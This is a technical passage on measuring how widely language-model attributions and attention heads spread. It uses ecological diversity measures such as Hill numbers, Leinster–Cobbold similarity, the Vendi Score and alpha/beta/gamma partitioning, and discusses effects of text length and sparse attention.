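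That is a sensible aim when words compete with image patches, but it makes the entropy depend on the tokenizer, as in the last row of the table. This dependence probably matters little in *DocXEval*, which ranks attribution methods separately for each model and dataset. It would be a problem if someone used the same scores to compare the breadth of two models.

Saifullah and colleagues give three reasons for grouping features. First, 512 tokens and one image otherwise yield hundreds of thousands of separate features, so explanations take a lot of computation to produce and evaluate. Second, people understand words more easily than fragments. Third, using the same groups for all methods makes the comparison fairer. Perturbation methods already work on groups, so their explanations are coarser and get lower complexity scores than those of gradient methods, which score every feature separately.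 The large gap in complexity between LIME and KernelSHAP, described in the introduction, remained after grouping, so the choice of unit can't explain it.

Grouping loses some information. *DePass* (2025), which describes an attribution method, notes that a high score on one fragment of a word can indicate what triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

If the shares come from removal effects, it is better to remove the whole unit at once than to add up the effects of removing each of its tokens. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* gives the example of "Palm" in the name of a Florida city. Changing only that token produces a city name that doesn't occur in normal text, and the model's output may change because the name is strange, not because information is missing. Captum, a software library for attribution, therefore lets users define the units, from single tokens up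 to full sentences.

### The grouping rule

At order 1, the breadth over small units and the breadth over large ones are linked by an exact rule. Write w₁, w₂, … for the documents' shares of the attribution, and H₁, H₂, … for the entropy among the tokens within each document. Then

H(tokens) = H(documents) + w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + …

The total entropy is the entropy between the groups plus the weighted average of the entropies within them. When the groups are documents, a token with a fraction *r* of its document's share *w* has a share *wr* of the total. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so −ln(*wr*) = −ln *w* − ln *r*. The total entropy is the average of −ln(*wr*), weighted by attribution. The average of −ln *w* is the entropy between documents, and the average of −ln *r* is the weighted average of the entropies within them.

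In a hypothetical example, a model's attribution is split equally between two documents. The first document's half is spread evenly over 10 tokens, and the second's over 1,000. The entropy between the documents is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The average entropy within them is half of ln 10 plus half of ln 1,000, or 4.61 nats. The total of 5.30 nats converts to 200 effective tokens, while the entropy between documents converts to 2 effective documents.

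Both figures are correct, and they answer different questions:

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| Does the answer draw on more than one document? | 2 effective documents |
| Over how much text is the attribution spread? | 200 effective tokens |
| How widely does the model draw on each document? | 10 tokens in the first, 1,000 in the second |

If the attribution in the second document narrowed to 10 tokens, the effective number of tokens would fall by 90%, from 200 to 20, but the effective number of documents would stay at 2. An overseer who wants to know whether a recommendation rests on a single source should therefore track the number of documents, since the drop in tokens would be a false alarm.

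The token figure also depends heavily on the order. For this example, Leinster and Cobbold's formula for combining groups gives 1,010 tokens at order 0, about 40 at order 2 and 20 at order infinity. The effective number of documents is 2 at every order because the two documents have equal shares.

The rule requires each token to belong to exactly one group. Some systems cut documents into overlapping passages before giving them to a model, so the same sentence can appear in two passages. You would first have to map the passages back to the original document.

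### Leinster and Cobbold's similarity matrix

Grouping treats two units as either the same or completely different, but two sentences in a contract can partly overlap. Leinster and Cobbold's measure allows for this.

The measure needs a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of categories, where 0 means that the two have nothing in common and 1 means that they are identical. These numbers form a table, the matrix Z, with ones on the diagonal. The first step is to calculate, for each category *i*, the average similarity between it and a randomly drawn unit of the total:

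(Zp)ᵢ = Zᵢ₁p₁ + Zᵢ₂p₂ + … + Zᵢₛpₛ

Leinster and Cobbold call this the category's "ordinariness". It is high if the category itself is common or if similar ones are. The effective number of order q is then

D = (p₁(Zp)₁^(q − 1) + … + pₛ(Zp)ₛ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

with the sum running over categories whose share is above zero. At order 1, you again take a limit, and the result is *e* to the power of the average of −ln (Zp)ᵢ. If different categories have nothing in common, each one's ordinariness is just its share, and the formula becomes the Hill number. At order 2, it is one divided by the average ordinariness.

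Take the text "spending less", which one tokenizer cuts into "sp", "ending" and "less", and suppose that each token has a third of the attention. If we count the two halves of "spending" as identical and "less" as unrelated to them, the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Share | Similarity to "sp" | Similarity to "ending" | Similarity to "less" | Ordinariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sp | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
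| ending | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| less | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

The average ordinariness is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3, or 5/9, so the effective number at order 2 falls from 3 to 9/5, or 1.8. Merging the two halves of "spending" first gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3, whose squares add up to 5/9, so the effective number is again 1.8. It is less than 2 because "spending" has twice the share of "less".

The two results agree at every order, because Leinster and Cobbold prove that merging identical categories never changes their measure. Miller (2026) proves a related result for order 1 in *Similarity-Sensitive Entropy under Representation Change and Inference*. If every similarity is 0 or 1 and the 1s divide the categories into separate groups, the logarithm of the measure equals the Shannon entropy of the groups. Counting words instead of tokens is therefore a special case of using a similarity matrix.

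The measure is also monotonic, meaning that raising the similarities can't increase diversity, so the plain Hill number is an upper limit. If the two new species in the community whose largest species was split have a similarity of 0.9, the effective number at order 1 rises from 2.45 to only 2.53, instead of to 3.72. Small errors in category boundaries cause only small errors in the result, which helps when a sentence splitter makes mistakes.

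Allowing for similarity can also reverse a comparison. Leinster and Cobbold use counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and the understorey of a rainforest in Ecuador. Three of the species belong to the genus *Memphis*, which makes up most of the canopy's butterflies. Leinster and Cobbold set the similarity to 0.5 between species of the same genus and to 0 between species of different genera. At order 2, the plain effective numbers calculated from their counts are 3.7 for the canopy and 3.2 for the understorey. With the similarities, they are 2.4 and 2.8.

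*Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* (Chiu and Chao, 2014) builds its effective numbers on distances between species instead. These give "the effective number of equally abundant and (functionally) equally distinct species", and they equal the ordinary Hill numbers whenever all species are equally far apart, however small the distance. Six equally common and equally distinct species of barnacle would therefore count as six, and a separate figure would show that the distances are small. Leinster and Cobbold's measure would give 1.09 at order 2 if each pair had a similarity of 0.9. That measure is easier to use for oversight, because a reader who sees only one number should not mistake six near-copies of a paragraph for six pieces of evidence.

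If you have similarities between sentences and want to count sections, you also need similarities between sections. Miller shows that merging sentences into sections can't raise the entropy if the similarity of two sections is the highest similarity between any sentence in one and any sentence in the other. However, this rule treats two long sections as identical if they share one sentence of legal boilerplate. Averaging the sentence similarities seems more reasonable for real documents, but then merging units can raise the measured breadth.

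### The Vendi Score

Sometimes you have a set of items and a way to compare them, but no shares. For example, a search tool might hand a model twenty passages, and you want to know how many distinct ones there are. (This measures what the model received, which may be much more than it used.)

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a measure that allows for similarity between items. You fill a table with the similarities between all *n* items, divide every entry by *n* and compute the table's eigenvalues, which measure how much of the items' variation lies along each of several independent directions. The eigenvalues add up to one, so you can treat them as shares. The Vendi Score is *e* to the power of their Shannon entropy. The similarity function must never produce negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, meets this condition.

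If the items are completely dissimilar, all *n* eigenvalues equal 1/*n* and the score is *n*; if they are all identical, the score is 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extends the score to every order q by applying the Hill formula to the eigenvalues. Pasarkar and Dieng found that the version of order infinity responds most strongly to duplicates. Friedman and Dieng also define a version for items with known shares, which multiplies each similarity by the square root of the product of the two items' shares instead of dividing by *n*. When the items are completely dissimilar, this version gives the ordinary effective number.

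For the three tokens of "spending less", the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so the score at order 2 is again 1.8. But the Vendi Score usually differs from Leinster and Cobbold's measure when similarities lie between 0 and 1. If "sp" and "ending" have a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi Score of order 2 is 2.57 and Leinster and Cobbold's measure is 2.25. At this order, the Vendi Score averages the squares of the similarities, so 0.5 counts as only 0.25. A report should state which measure it uses.

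Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity: Axioms and Challenges*, tested fourteen diversity measures and found that the Vendi Score lacks monotonicity. In their example, three points lie on a circle and the third moves further away from the other two. The score should rise, but it drops from 1.941 to 1.916 as a negative similarity goes from −0.42 to −0.50. Replacing an item's vector with its exact opposite doesn't change the eigenvalues, so the score treats strongly opposed items as similar. This matters if you use cosine similarity, which can be negative.

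Leinster and Cobbold's measure passed the monotonicity test but failed a test that requires diversity to fall when a copy of another item replaces a unique one. In a second example with three points on a circle, the middle point starts close to the third and moves until the two coincide. At order 2, the effective number rises from 1.53 to 1.70 because the middle point also moves away from the first. None of the fourteen measures passed all three of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's tests (the third was continuity). They constructed two measures that do, but these take far too long to compute for large collections. The failure with copies matters little here because a language model's input rarely changes in this way between two measurements, but the measure shouldn't be the only check for duplicated text.

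Using larger units also takes less computing time. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the time needed for the Vendi Score generally grows with the cube of the number of items. This is manageable for 300 sentences, but a table of similarities between a million tokens would have a trillion entries. There are shortcuts when each item has a short vector. Leinster and Cobbold describe a way to estimate their measure without a full table, and they suggest using it for microbes that nobody has sorted into species. At order 2, you repeatedly draw two individuals at random, record how similar they are, and divide 1 by the average similarity. For a text, you could draw two sentences each time, with each sentence's chance of being drawn equal to its share of the attribution.

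### The objection to similarity matrices

For text, the similarities usually come from an embedding model, a network that turns each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The breadth measure then depends on how a second network represents meaning, and that network may share the flaws of the model under test. For example, "The valve is safe" and "The valve is not safe" differ only by the word "not". If both networks give that word too little weight, the measure counts contradictory evidence as repetition.

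The choice of similarity can change the score greatly. When Friedman and Dieng scored the same set of small photographs twice, the Vendi Score was 19.50 with similarities from a network trained to recognize objects and 3.52 with similarities based on raw pixels. The choice also affected which of two image generators looked more diverse. DenseFlow scored higher than VDVAE with the network similarities (13.55 to 12.87) but lower with the pixel similarities (2.94 to 3.34).

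Van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, objects to pairwise similarities of any kind because the choice among them is ad hoc and they don't show in what way two items are alike. In van Dam's example, three industries have three occupations each. In one case, all three share one occupation, so there are seven occupations in total. In the other, each pair of industries shares a different occupation, so there are six. Every pair has the same similarity in both cases (one shared occupation out of five), so no measure based on pairwise similarities can distinguish them. Van Dam instead divides the effective number of occupations in all industries combined by the average number within one industry, which gives 2.08 in the first case and 1.89 in the second. The same approach could work for documents, but someone would first have to list the facts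 in each.

Leinster and Cobbold reply that diversity is subjective and that different similarities correspond to different questions. Two strains of a malaria parasite look nearly identical if you compare their whole genomes, but a researcher who studies how the immune system recognizes them should compare only the relevant genes. They add that leaving the matrix out is also an assumption, because it treats different species as having nothing in common.

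This answer works well in ecology but only partly meets the objection for neural networks. The plain count ignores similarities, which can only make breadth look too high. An embedding model can be wrong in either direction, and its mistakes may coincide with those of the model it helps to check. The right measure of similarity also depends on what the overseer wants to know. For example, two independent sensors reporting the same temperature are stronger evidence together than either is alone, but a matrix based on meaning would count their log entries as one because the text is nearly identical.

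A fixed matrix, like the butterfly one, follows a simple rule chosen in advance, so it doesn't depend on a second network. For instance, two passages could have a similarity of 1 if they are exact copies, 0.5 if they come from the same section and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 is arbitrary, as Leinster and Cobbold admit of their own value, but you can check whether changing it alters the result. With their butterfly counts, the understorey is more diverse at order 2 for any same-genus similarity above about 0.2, so the comparison doesn't depend on the exact value.

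Similarities from an embedding model need broader checks, ideally with a second embedding model from a different developer. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of creativity and diversity in AI-assisted programming, measured the variety of 73 website designs and found a Vendi Score of 12.0 at order 2. Leaving out any single site kept the score between 11.7 and 12.4, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 9.1 to 15.0. But comparing only the top part of each page raised the score to as much as 16.3, which is outside that interval. Sorting the sites into six fixed types, with each site that fitted none of them counted separately, gave 6.0 at order 2 and 8.0 at order 1. The score therefore depended more on what was compared and how it was grouped than on which sites were in the sample.

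Reporting the plain effective number next to the adjusted one shows how much of the result depends on the similarity matrix. For example, a plant manager might read "effectively 12 sections, or 7 after allowing for repeated content." If the two numbers are far apart, someone should check which sections are counted as similar before relying on either number.

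## Combining attention heads and comparing texts of different length

Each effective number so far describes a single list of shares, but a language model produces a separate row of attention weights for every head, in every layer, for every token it processes. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 512,000 rows when it writes a 500-token answer. The result of combining them into one figure depends on whether we average the rows and then compute the entropy, or compute each row's entropy and then average the entropies.

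The result depends on whether you average across heads before or after computing the entropy. Suppose one head puts all its weight on "valve" and another puts all its weight on "pressure". Each head's row of attention weights has an entropy of zero, so the average entropy is also zero, or one effective token. If you average the rows first, each word has a weight of 0.5, and the entropy is 0.69 nats, or two effective tokens. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how widely a typical head attends, while the second measures how widely the heads attend together.

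### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

Ecologists have the same problem with landscapes. If ten valleys have five equally common species each, the region could have anywhere from five to fifty species. In 1960, R. H. Whittaker introduced the terms alpha, beta and gamma diversity. Alpha is the average diversity within a site, gamma is the diversity of all the sites pooled, and beta is gamma divided by alpha. If all ten valleys have the same five species, alpha and gamma are both 5 and beta is 1. If no two valleys share a species, gamma is 50 and beta is 10.

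To apply this to attention, treat each head as a site and each token as a species. Write **p**ⱼ for the row of head *j*, Hⱼ for its entropy and wⱼ for its weight in the average, with the weights adding up to one. At order 1,

ln α = w₁H₁ + w₂H₂ + … + wₘHₘ

ln γ = H(w₁**p**₁ + w₂**p**₂ + … + wₘ**p**ₘ)

β = γ / α

Alpha is calculated from the average of the heads' entropies, and gamma from the entropy of their average row. In the example, alpha is 1, gamma is 2 and beta is 2. Alpha reflects how hard it is to guess which token a unit of attention went to if you know which head it came from, and gamma reflects how hard it is if you don't. Knowing the head can't make guessing harder on average, so gamma can never be lower than alpha at this order.

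For *m* equally weighted heads, beta runs from 1, when all the rows are identical, to *m*, when no two heads share a token, so it is an effective number of distinct heads. But beta measures only where the heads attend. Two heads can attend to the same word and copy different information from it, so a beta of 1 doesn't show that one of them is superfluous. Attention sinks also lower beta. If one sink receives 70% of every head's weight, 32 heads that share no other token have a beta of only 2.8.

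### Heads, layers and query positions

You can pool over the tokens being processed (the query positions) in the same way. Some heads always attend to the previous token. Such a head has a breadth of 1 at each position, but a breadth of 1,000 when pooled over 1,000 positions, because it attends to a different token at each one.

In oversight, the choice between alpha and gamma can reverse a comparison. Suppose an AI system writes a 40-sentence recommendation on the plant restart, and each sentence draws on a different one of the file's 40 sections. Alpha is 1 and gamma is 40. In a second recommendation, every sentence draws equally on the same three sections, so alpha and gamma are both 3. A monitor that averages entropies sentence by sentence would rate the second recommendation three times as broad as the first, although the second draws on only three of the 40 sections. The person signing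 off needs gamma to learn how much of the file the system used, and the breadth of a single crucial sentence to check whether that sentence rests on one source.

With several levels, you can pool one after another and record how much the effective number grows at each step. At order 1, the growth factors multiply to give the total, but the size of each factor depends on which level you pool first. Suppose that two heads process two tokens, and each row puts all its weight on word A or word B:

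| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | A | B |
| Head 2 | B | A |

Every row has a breadth of 1, and all four together have a breadth of 2. If you pool over the tokens first, each head covers A and B equally, so the factor is 2 for tokens and 1 for heads, and the heads appear identical. Pooling over the heads first gives a factor of 2 for heads and 1 for tokens. The statement "the heads differ by a factor of two" is therefore incomplete without the order of pooling.

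Pooling over layers is harder to justify. The vectors in later layers mix information from several tokens, so a weight on position 40 in layer 20 isn't directly comparable to a weight on position 40 in layer 1. Reporting alpha and gamma separately for each layer is usually better.

### How much each head should count

Researchers usually give every head the same weight, which is simple but counts a nearly inactive head as much as any other. Suppose a narrow head puts all its attention on one token and a broad head spreads its attention evenly over a hundred others. With equal weights, alpha is 10 and gamma is 20. If the narrow head's output vector is nine times as long as the broad head's, weighting the heads by output length lowers alpha to 1.6 and gamma to 2.2. These values describe the layer more fairly, because most of its output comes from the narrow head.

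A condition from ecology also favors this weighting. *How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) requires the split into alpha and beta to be "invariant under shattering". If a surveyor draws a line through a well-mixed meadow and counts it as two sites, alpha, beta and gamma should all stay the same, because the line has created no new community. The equivalent for a network is to replace one head with two exact copies that each contribute half of its output, so that the network still computes the same thing. If you copy the narrow head and weight all three heads equally, alpha falls from 10 to 4.6. With weights based on output length, each copy has half the weight of the original, and alpha stays at 1.6.

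Output length only approximates importance, because two long outputs can cancel each other out, or later layers may not use them. The head weights learned by Cohen-Wang and colleagues reflect more closely what matters for the answer, but learning them requires many deletion experiments.

An average over heads can also mix two very different kinds of head. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots each head's entropy token by token. The entropy of rigid heads stays below a tiny value, such as 0.00001 nats, for every token, while the entropy of other heads varies with the token. If half the heads are rigid and each of the others halves its effective number of tokens, the overall alpha falls by only 29%. Plotting the distribution over heads would show the change much more clearly.

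### Single heads, and orders other than 1

Reeve and colleagues also require that the figure for a site depend only on that site and the pooled region, however the rest is divided, and that sites be directly comparable. They therefore define a separate beta for each site. For a single head at order 1, beta is *e* to the power of the average of ln(*p*/*p̄*), where *p* is the head's weight on a token, *p̄* is the pooled weight on that token, and the average is weighted by *p*.

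Computing beta for each head can reveal an outlier that is hard to see in the overall beta. Suppose that 31 of 32 equally weighted heads put all their weight on the same token and one head puts all its weight on another. The overall beta is only 1.15, which suggests that the heads nearly all agree. But the odd head has a beta of 32, while each of the others has 1.03. An auditor would want to know about the odd head if, for example, it were the only one that attends to a note about a broken sensor.

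The geometric mean can fail at other orders. Averaging order-2 entropies again gives a geometric mean of the heads' effective numbers, but this mean can be larger than gamma. For example, two equally weighted heads that share no tokens and attend evenly to 2 and 50 tokens have a geometric mean of 10, but their pooled row has an order-2 breadth of only 7.7. Beta would then be below 1, which makes no sense for a number of distinct heads. Reeve and colleagues use a different kind of average for each order. At order 2 they use the harmonic mean, which gives an alpha of 3.8 and a beta of 2 in this example.

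Even then, ecologists disagree about what to do when the groups differ in size. Jost requires alpha and beta together to determine gamma, so he gives large groups extra weight at orders above 1, which breaks invariance under shattering. For the same narrow and broad heads, with outputs of equal length, Jost's order-2 alpha is 1.98, but it rises to 2.94 if you split the narrow head into two half-sized copies. Reeve and colleagues' alpha stays at 1.98, but they give up the rule that alpha times beta always equals gamma. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their order-2 alpha and beta multiply to 1.35, while gamma is 1.23.

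Invariance under shattering seems to matter more for attention heads because the number of heads is a design choice. At order 1, the two approaches agree and the multiplication rule holds for any weights. Order 1 is therefore the easiest choice for splitting breadth among heads, even if you also report order 2 for the pooled row.

### Published figures average in different orders

Three papers from 2026 measure alpha and average its entropy over heads. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares six language models from different families by computing the entropy of each head's row and then averaging over heads and layers. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues average over query positions, heads and layers. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* uses order-2 Rényi entropy and averages first over the tokens of one section,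 such as the question or the answer, and then over heads.

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* instead averages the weights of all the heads in one middle layer before computing the entropy, so its measure is a gamma over heads. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) also averages the heads first. It then uses the layer with the highest or lowest entropy to help choose the model's next word.

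| Source | Step before the entropy | Step after the entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Convergence Without Understanding* | None | Average over heads and layers | Alpha |
| Muhtar and colleagues | None | Average over queries, heads and layers | Alpha |
| *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* | None | Average over a section's tokens, then heads | Alpha, order 2 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | Average over the heads of one layer | Divide by the maximum | Gamma over heads, normalized |
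| *Attention-Guided Layer Selection* | Average over the heads of each layer | Choose one layer | Gamma over heads |

With 32 equally weighted heads, gamma can be up to 32 times alpha, or 3.5 nats higher in entropy. Their ratio, beta, differs between models, layers and texts, so no constant converts one into the other. The two can also rank layers in opposite order. Suppose each of four heads in one layer attends to a different single token, while all four heads in another layer attend equally to the same two tokens. The first layer has an alpha of 1 and a gamma of 4, and the second has 2 for both. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection* would pick the first layer as the broader, but a method that averages entropies would pick the second.

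The number of positions that attention can cover may also differ. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports raw entropies for two types of attention, one covering the whole prompt and the other only part of it, so their maximum entropies differ. If the prompt had 1,000 tokens and the part had 100, perfectly even attention would score 6.9 nats over the whole prompt and 4.6 over the part. The paper points out the difference and uses the figures only to suggest hypotheses.

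### Why breadth grows with the length of the text

The maximum entropy for N tokens is ln N, so doubling the text length raises it by 0.69 nats. Averaging over all query positions lowers the maximum, because early tokens have few tokens to attend to. If a model attends evenly throughout a 1,000-token text, the average entropy is 5.9 nats, or 370 effective tokens, rather than 6.9 nats.

A higher maximum need not raise the entropy itself, because a head could keep attending to the same ten tokens, but the softmax makes this difficult. Suppose that every score lies between −*a* and *a*, however long the text is. Each exponential then lies between *e*⁻ᵃ and *e*ᵃ, and the sum over L tokens lies between L*e*⁻ᵃ and L*e*ᵃ, so every attention weight lies between *e*⁻²ᵃ/L and *e*²ᵃ/L. As L grows, all the weights shrink towards zero at the same rate, and once the text is long enough, the effective number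 of tokens grows at least in proportion to L.

Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, prove this for the softmax and for any similar function that doesn't take the length of the text into account. They also gave GPT-2, a small and old language model, passages of *War and Peace* of up to 1,024 tokens and selected the tokens that received the most attention. Once they selected more than about 6% of the tokens, the distance between the selected and the other tokens was statistically indistinguishable from that for a random selection. This supports the idea that attention can single out only a small part of a text, although they measured distances between vectors, not entropy.

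The bounds can be very loose in practice. If scores can differ by 10, the upper bound rules out nothing in a text of 1,000 tokens. But dilution can set in quickly once the text is long enough. In this invented example, one relevant token has a score of 10 and all the others have a score of 0:

| Tokens in the text | Weight on the relevant token | Raw entropy (nats) | Effective tokens | Normalized entropy |
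|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 3.50 | 33 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 9.91 | 20,000 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 13.62 | 820,000 | 0.99 |

The relevant token's score always exceeds the others by 10, yet the head goes from attending almost only to that token to attending almost evenly to all tokens.

Entropy can keep rising with the length of the text while the head's output barely changes. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the tokens all come from the same statistical source, the output approaches a fixed limit as tokens are added. Under the paper's assumptions, the gap to that limit shrinks at best like one over the square root of the number of tokens, and far more slowly when attention is close to all-or-nothing.

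Some models correct for length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document in a large collection to dilution, and tests multiplying all scores by *s* ln N, where *s* is adjustable. If a token's original score exceeds all others by *g*, its exponential after this scaling is N^(*sg*) times as large as each of theirs. There are N − 1 others, so in a long text the token keeps most of the weight if *sg* is above 1 and loses it if *sg* is below 1. A model with this correction can have much lower entropy on long texts than one without it, so their raw entropies aren't comparable.

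### Four versions of attention entropy

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* defines four versions of attention entropy, which respond differently to length:

| Version | Calculation | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | Entropy over all visible tokens | Whether breadth rose because the head changed or because the text got longer |
| Normalized | Raw entropy divided by ln N | How many tokens the head attends to |
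| Top-k | Keep the k largest weights, rescale them to add up to one, then compute the entropy | All the attention outside those k tokens |
| Fixed-window | Keep only the first K visible positions (256 in the paper), rescale, then compute the entropy | All later text, and how little weight the window may hold |

In the invented example with one relevant token, the top-10 entropy is about 0.004 nats at every length, so it doesn't show that the relevant token's weight falls from 0.96 to 0.02 as the text gets longer. The fixed-window entropy doesn't change with length either, but it is 0.13 nats if the relevant token is among the first 256 and 5.55 nats if it comes later. Prompts in the study can have up to 1,024 tokens, so the window can end before the model's own reasoning begins. The window also includes the first token, where an attention sink usually occurs.

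Normalizing doesn't remove the effect of length, since the normalized entropy in the example rises from 0.07 to 0.99. Normalizing can also make a head appear to narrow as the text grows, even if the head always attends evenly to ten tokens.

One of the paper's results reversed when the researchers used normalized instead of raw entropy. They trained language models to solve maths problems and ranked the tokens of each response by attention entropy, calling the lowest 20% "anchors" and the highest 20% "explorers". Explorers attended to text much further back than anchors did when ranked by raw entropy, but slightly less far back when ranked by normalized entropy. Later tokens can attend to more text, so they tend to have higher raw entropy, and some of that text is further away. When the researchers ranked only the first 512 tokens of each response by raw entropy, the difference in distance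 became much smaller.

Anchors also needed fewer positions than explorers to account for a given share of their attention in every version the researchers checked. The researchers conclude that entropy measures how concentrated attention is, not how far it reaches. That is right, but the consistency across versions is weak evidence for anything more. The number of positions needed is itself close to a measure of entropy, so groups chosen for low and high entropy should differ in that number.

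### Adding earlier text to the same queries

If you compare a short contract with a long one, the topic, the question and the wording change along with the length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using the same passages at every length. They take 100 long passages and feed the model the last 8K (about 8,000) tokens of each, then the last 16K, 32K and 64K. They measure attention only for the final 16 tokens. The longer versions add only earlier text, so the last 8K tokens, including those 16, are identical in every version.

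For each passage, token, layer and head, they subtract the entropy at 8K from the entropy at the longer length. They take the absolute value of each difference before averaging, so a head that broadens and a head that narrows can't cancel out.

The tested models had 345 million parameters and were all trained on texts of 8K tokens. With ordinary attention, the average entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8K to 7.07 at 64K, or from about 85 to 1,180 effective tokens. The effective number grew about fourteenfold while the text grew only eightfold. The maximum possible entropy rose by 2.08 nats, less than the 2.63 rise in measured entropy, so the higher maximum doesn't fully explain the rise. The average absolute change was 2.635 nats, almost the same as the rise in the average, so nearly all the large changes must have been increases.

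This design still doesn't show why attention spread out. The added text comes from the same passage and may be relevant, in which case broader attention could be appropriate. Adding unrelated text instead would address this problem. The models were also trained on sequences of at most 8K tokens, so part of the rise may come from unfamiliar positions. Repeating the test within the training length would address that.

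Hu and colleagues also sharpened the attention by multiplying each query by a factor that grows slowly beyond 8K and reaches about 1.2 at 64K. This halved the average change in entropy, to 1.31 nats. So a small adjustment to the attention formula can greatly change a breadth figure, even without retraining.

### Attention with a fixed budget

Many long-context models save computing time with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only part of the text. Fixing the size of that part also fixes the maximum breadth. Hu and colleagues tested a design called HiLS, in which each layer selects 32 chunks of 63 text tokens and also attends to the most recent 512 tokens. A row can therefore cover at most 2,528 tokens, which limits the entropy to 7.8 nats whether the text has 8,000 tokens or a million. With ordinary attention, the limit for a text of 64K tokens is 11.1 nats.

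The table gives the average change in entropy from 8K, in nats. RoPE and HoPE both encode token positions by rotating queries and keys, but HoPE keeps only the faster rotations.

| Attention | Position encoding | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | HoPE | 0.71 | 1.66 | 2.64 |
| DashAttention (variable budget) | HoPE | 0.51 | 1.03 | 1.38 |
| Native Sparse Attention (fixed selection budget) | HoPE | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
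| HiLS (fixed budget) | HoPE | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| HiLS (fixed budget) | None | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1.45 |
| HiLS (fixed budget) | RoPE | 2.37 | 1.67 | 1.73 |

With the same position encoding, entropy changed far less in the two designs with fixed budgets than in ordinary attention. Part of that stability would appear with any file, because the rows of a HiLS model can't spread beyond the budget. Stable entropy alone therefore doesn't show that the model stays focused as files get longer. It also doesn't show that the model selects the right chunks, and the two stable designs differed greatly in how well they found information in long texts.

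A fixed budget limits entropy but doesn't keep it stable, because entropy can still vary widely below the limit. With the same budget, HiLS's entropy changed seven to nine times as much at 64K with RoPE or no position encoding as it did with HoPE. The table omits the signs of the changes, so it doesn't show whether attention in these models became broader or narrower.

The limit doesn't apply to every design with a fixed selection budget, either. Native Sparse Attention also attends to compressed summaries of blocks of text. Hu and colleagues spread the weight on each summary over the tokens it covers, so its attention rows can extend beyond the selected blocks. In DashAttention, the number of blocks can grow with the text, which probably explains why its entropy changed more. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that a softmax over a fixed number of top-scoring tokens doesn't disperse as the text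 grows. It also proves that combining heads with a softmax does cause dispersion, so attention can still disperse in a model that selects tokens sparsely.

For a sparse model, it makes sense to report the maximum possible breadth next to the measured one, as in "effectively 900 tokens out of a possible 2,528", so readers can see how close the measurement is to its limit. It also helps to report gamma over layers or over the tokens of the answer, because different rows can select different chunks, and their combined breadth can exceed the limit on a single row.

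### Training on longer texts

The length of training sequences affects attention entropy even when the architecture and test text stay the same. Muhtar and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using proportionally fewer steps for longer sequences to keep total computation equal. They then tested every model on held-out texts of several lengths. At every test length, models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy. These models also had a larger share of attention weights below 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001.

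This doesn't contradict the finding that attention spreads out in longer texts. That happens when a trained model processes more text and its scores stay within the same range, but training on longer sequences can change the scores. Muhtar and colleagues suggest that a softmax over more tokens is more sharply peaked, but the bounds above imply the opposite for scores in a fixed range. It seems more likely that models trained on long texts learn larger gaps between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens, since a small gap would no longer be enough to concentrate attention. Comparing the trained models' scores would test this.

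Because each model was trained with the same amount of computation, the model trained on 256 tokens took 32 times as many training steps as the model trained on 8,192, so the difference in entropy could partly come from the number of steps. Lower entropy didn't consistently go with better predictions. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 18.5 at the shortest training length to 14.5 at 2,048 tokens but rose to 16.3 at 8,192.

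If a company replaces its model with one trained on longer texts, attention entropy measured on the same incident files may therefore fall, even if the new model uses just as much of each file.

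## Correcting for incomplete samples

The calculations so far assume that the list of shares is complete. Leinster makes the same assumption, but mentions a problem it leaves unsolved. If one survey finds 10 species among 50 individuals and another finds 18 among 100, it isn't clear which community is more diverse, because the second survey had more chances to find rare species. The same problem may arise when measuring a neural network on a limited number of prompts, deletions or training documents.

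### Census or sample

A fully recorded attention row is a census, because it includes the weight of every token that the head could attend to. Its effective number is therefore exact, and a correction for missing categories would make it wrong. But if you use the row to describe how the model reads contracts in general, it is one observation in a sample. It helps to write down what set you want to describe before you choose a correction.

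| What you recorded | What it stands for | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One full attention row | Itself | Nothing |
| Full rows from 200 prompts | All prompts the model receives | How much breadth varies between prompts |
| The 10 largest weights in a row | The full row | How the rest of the weight is divided |
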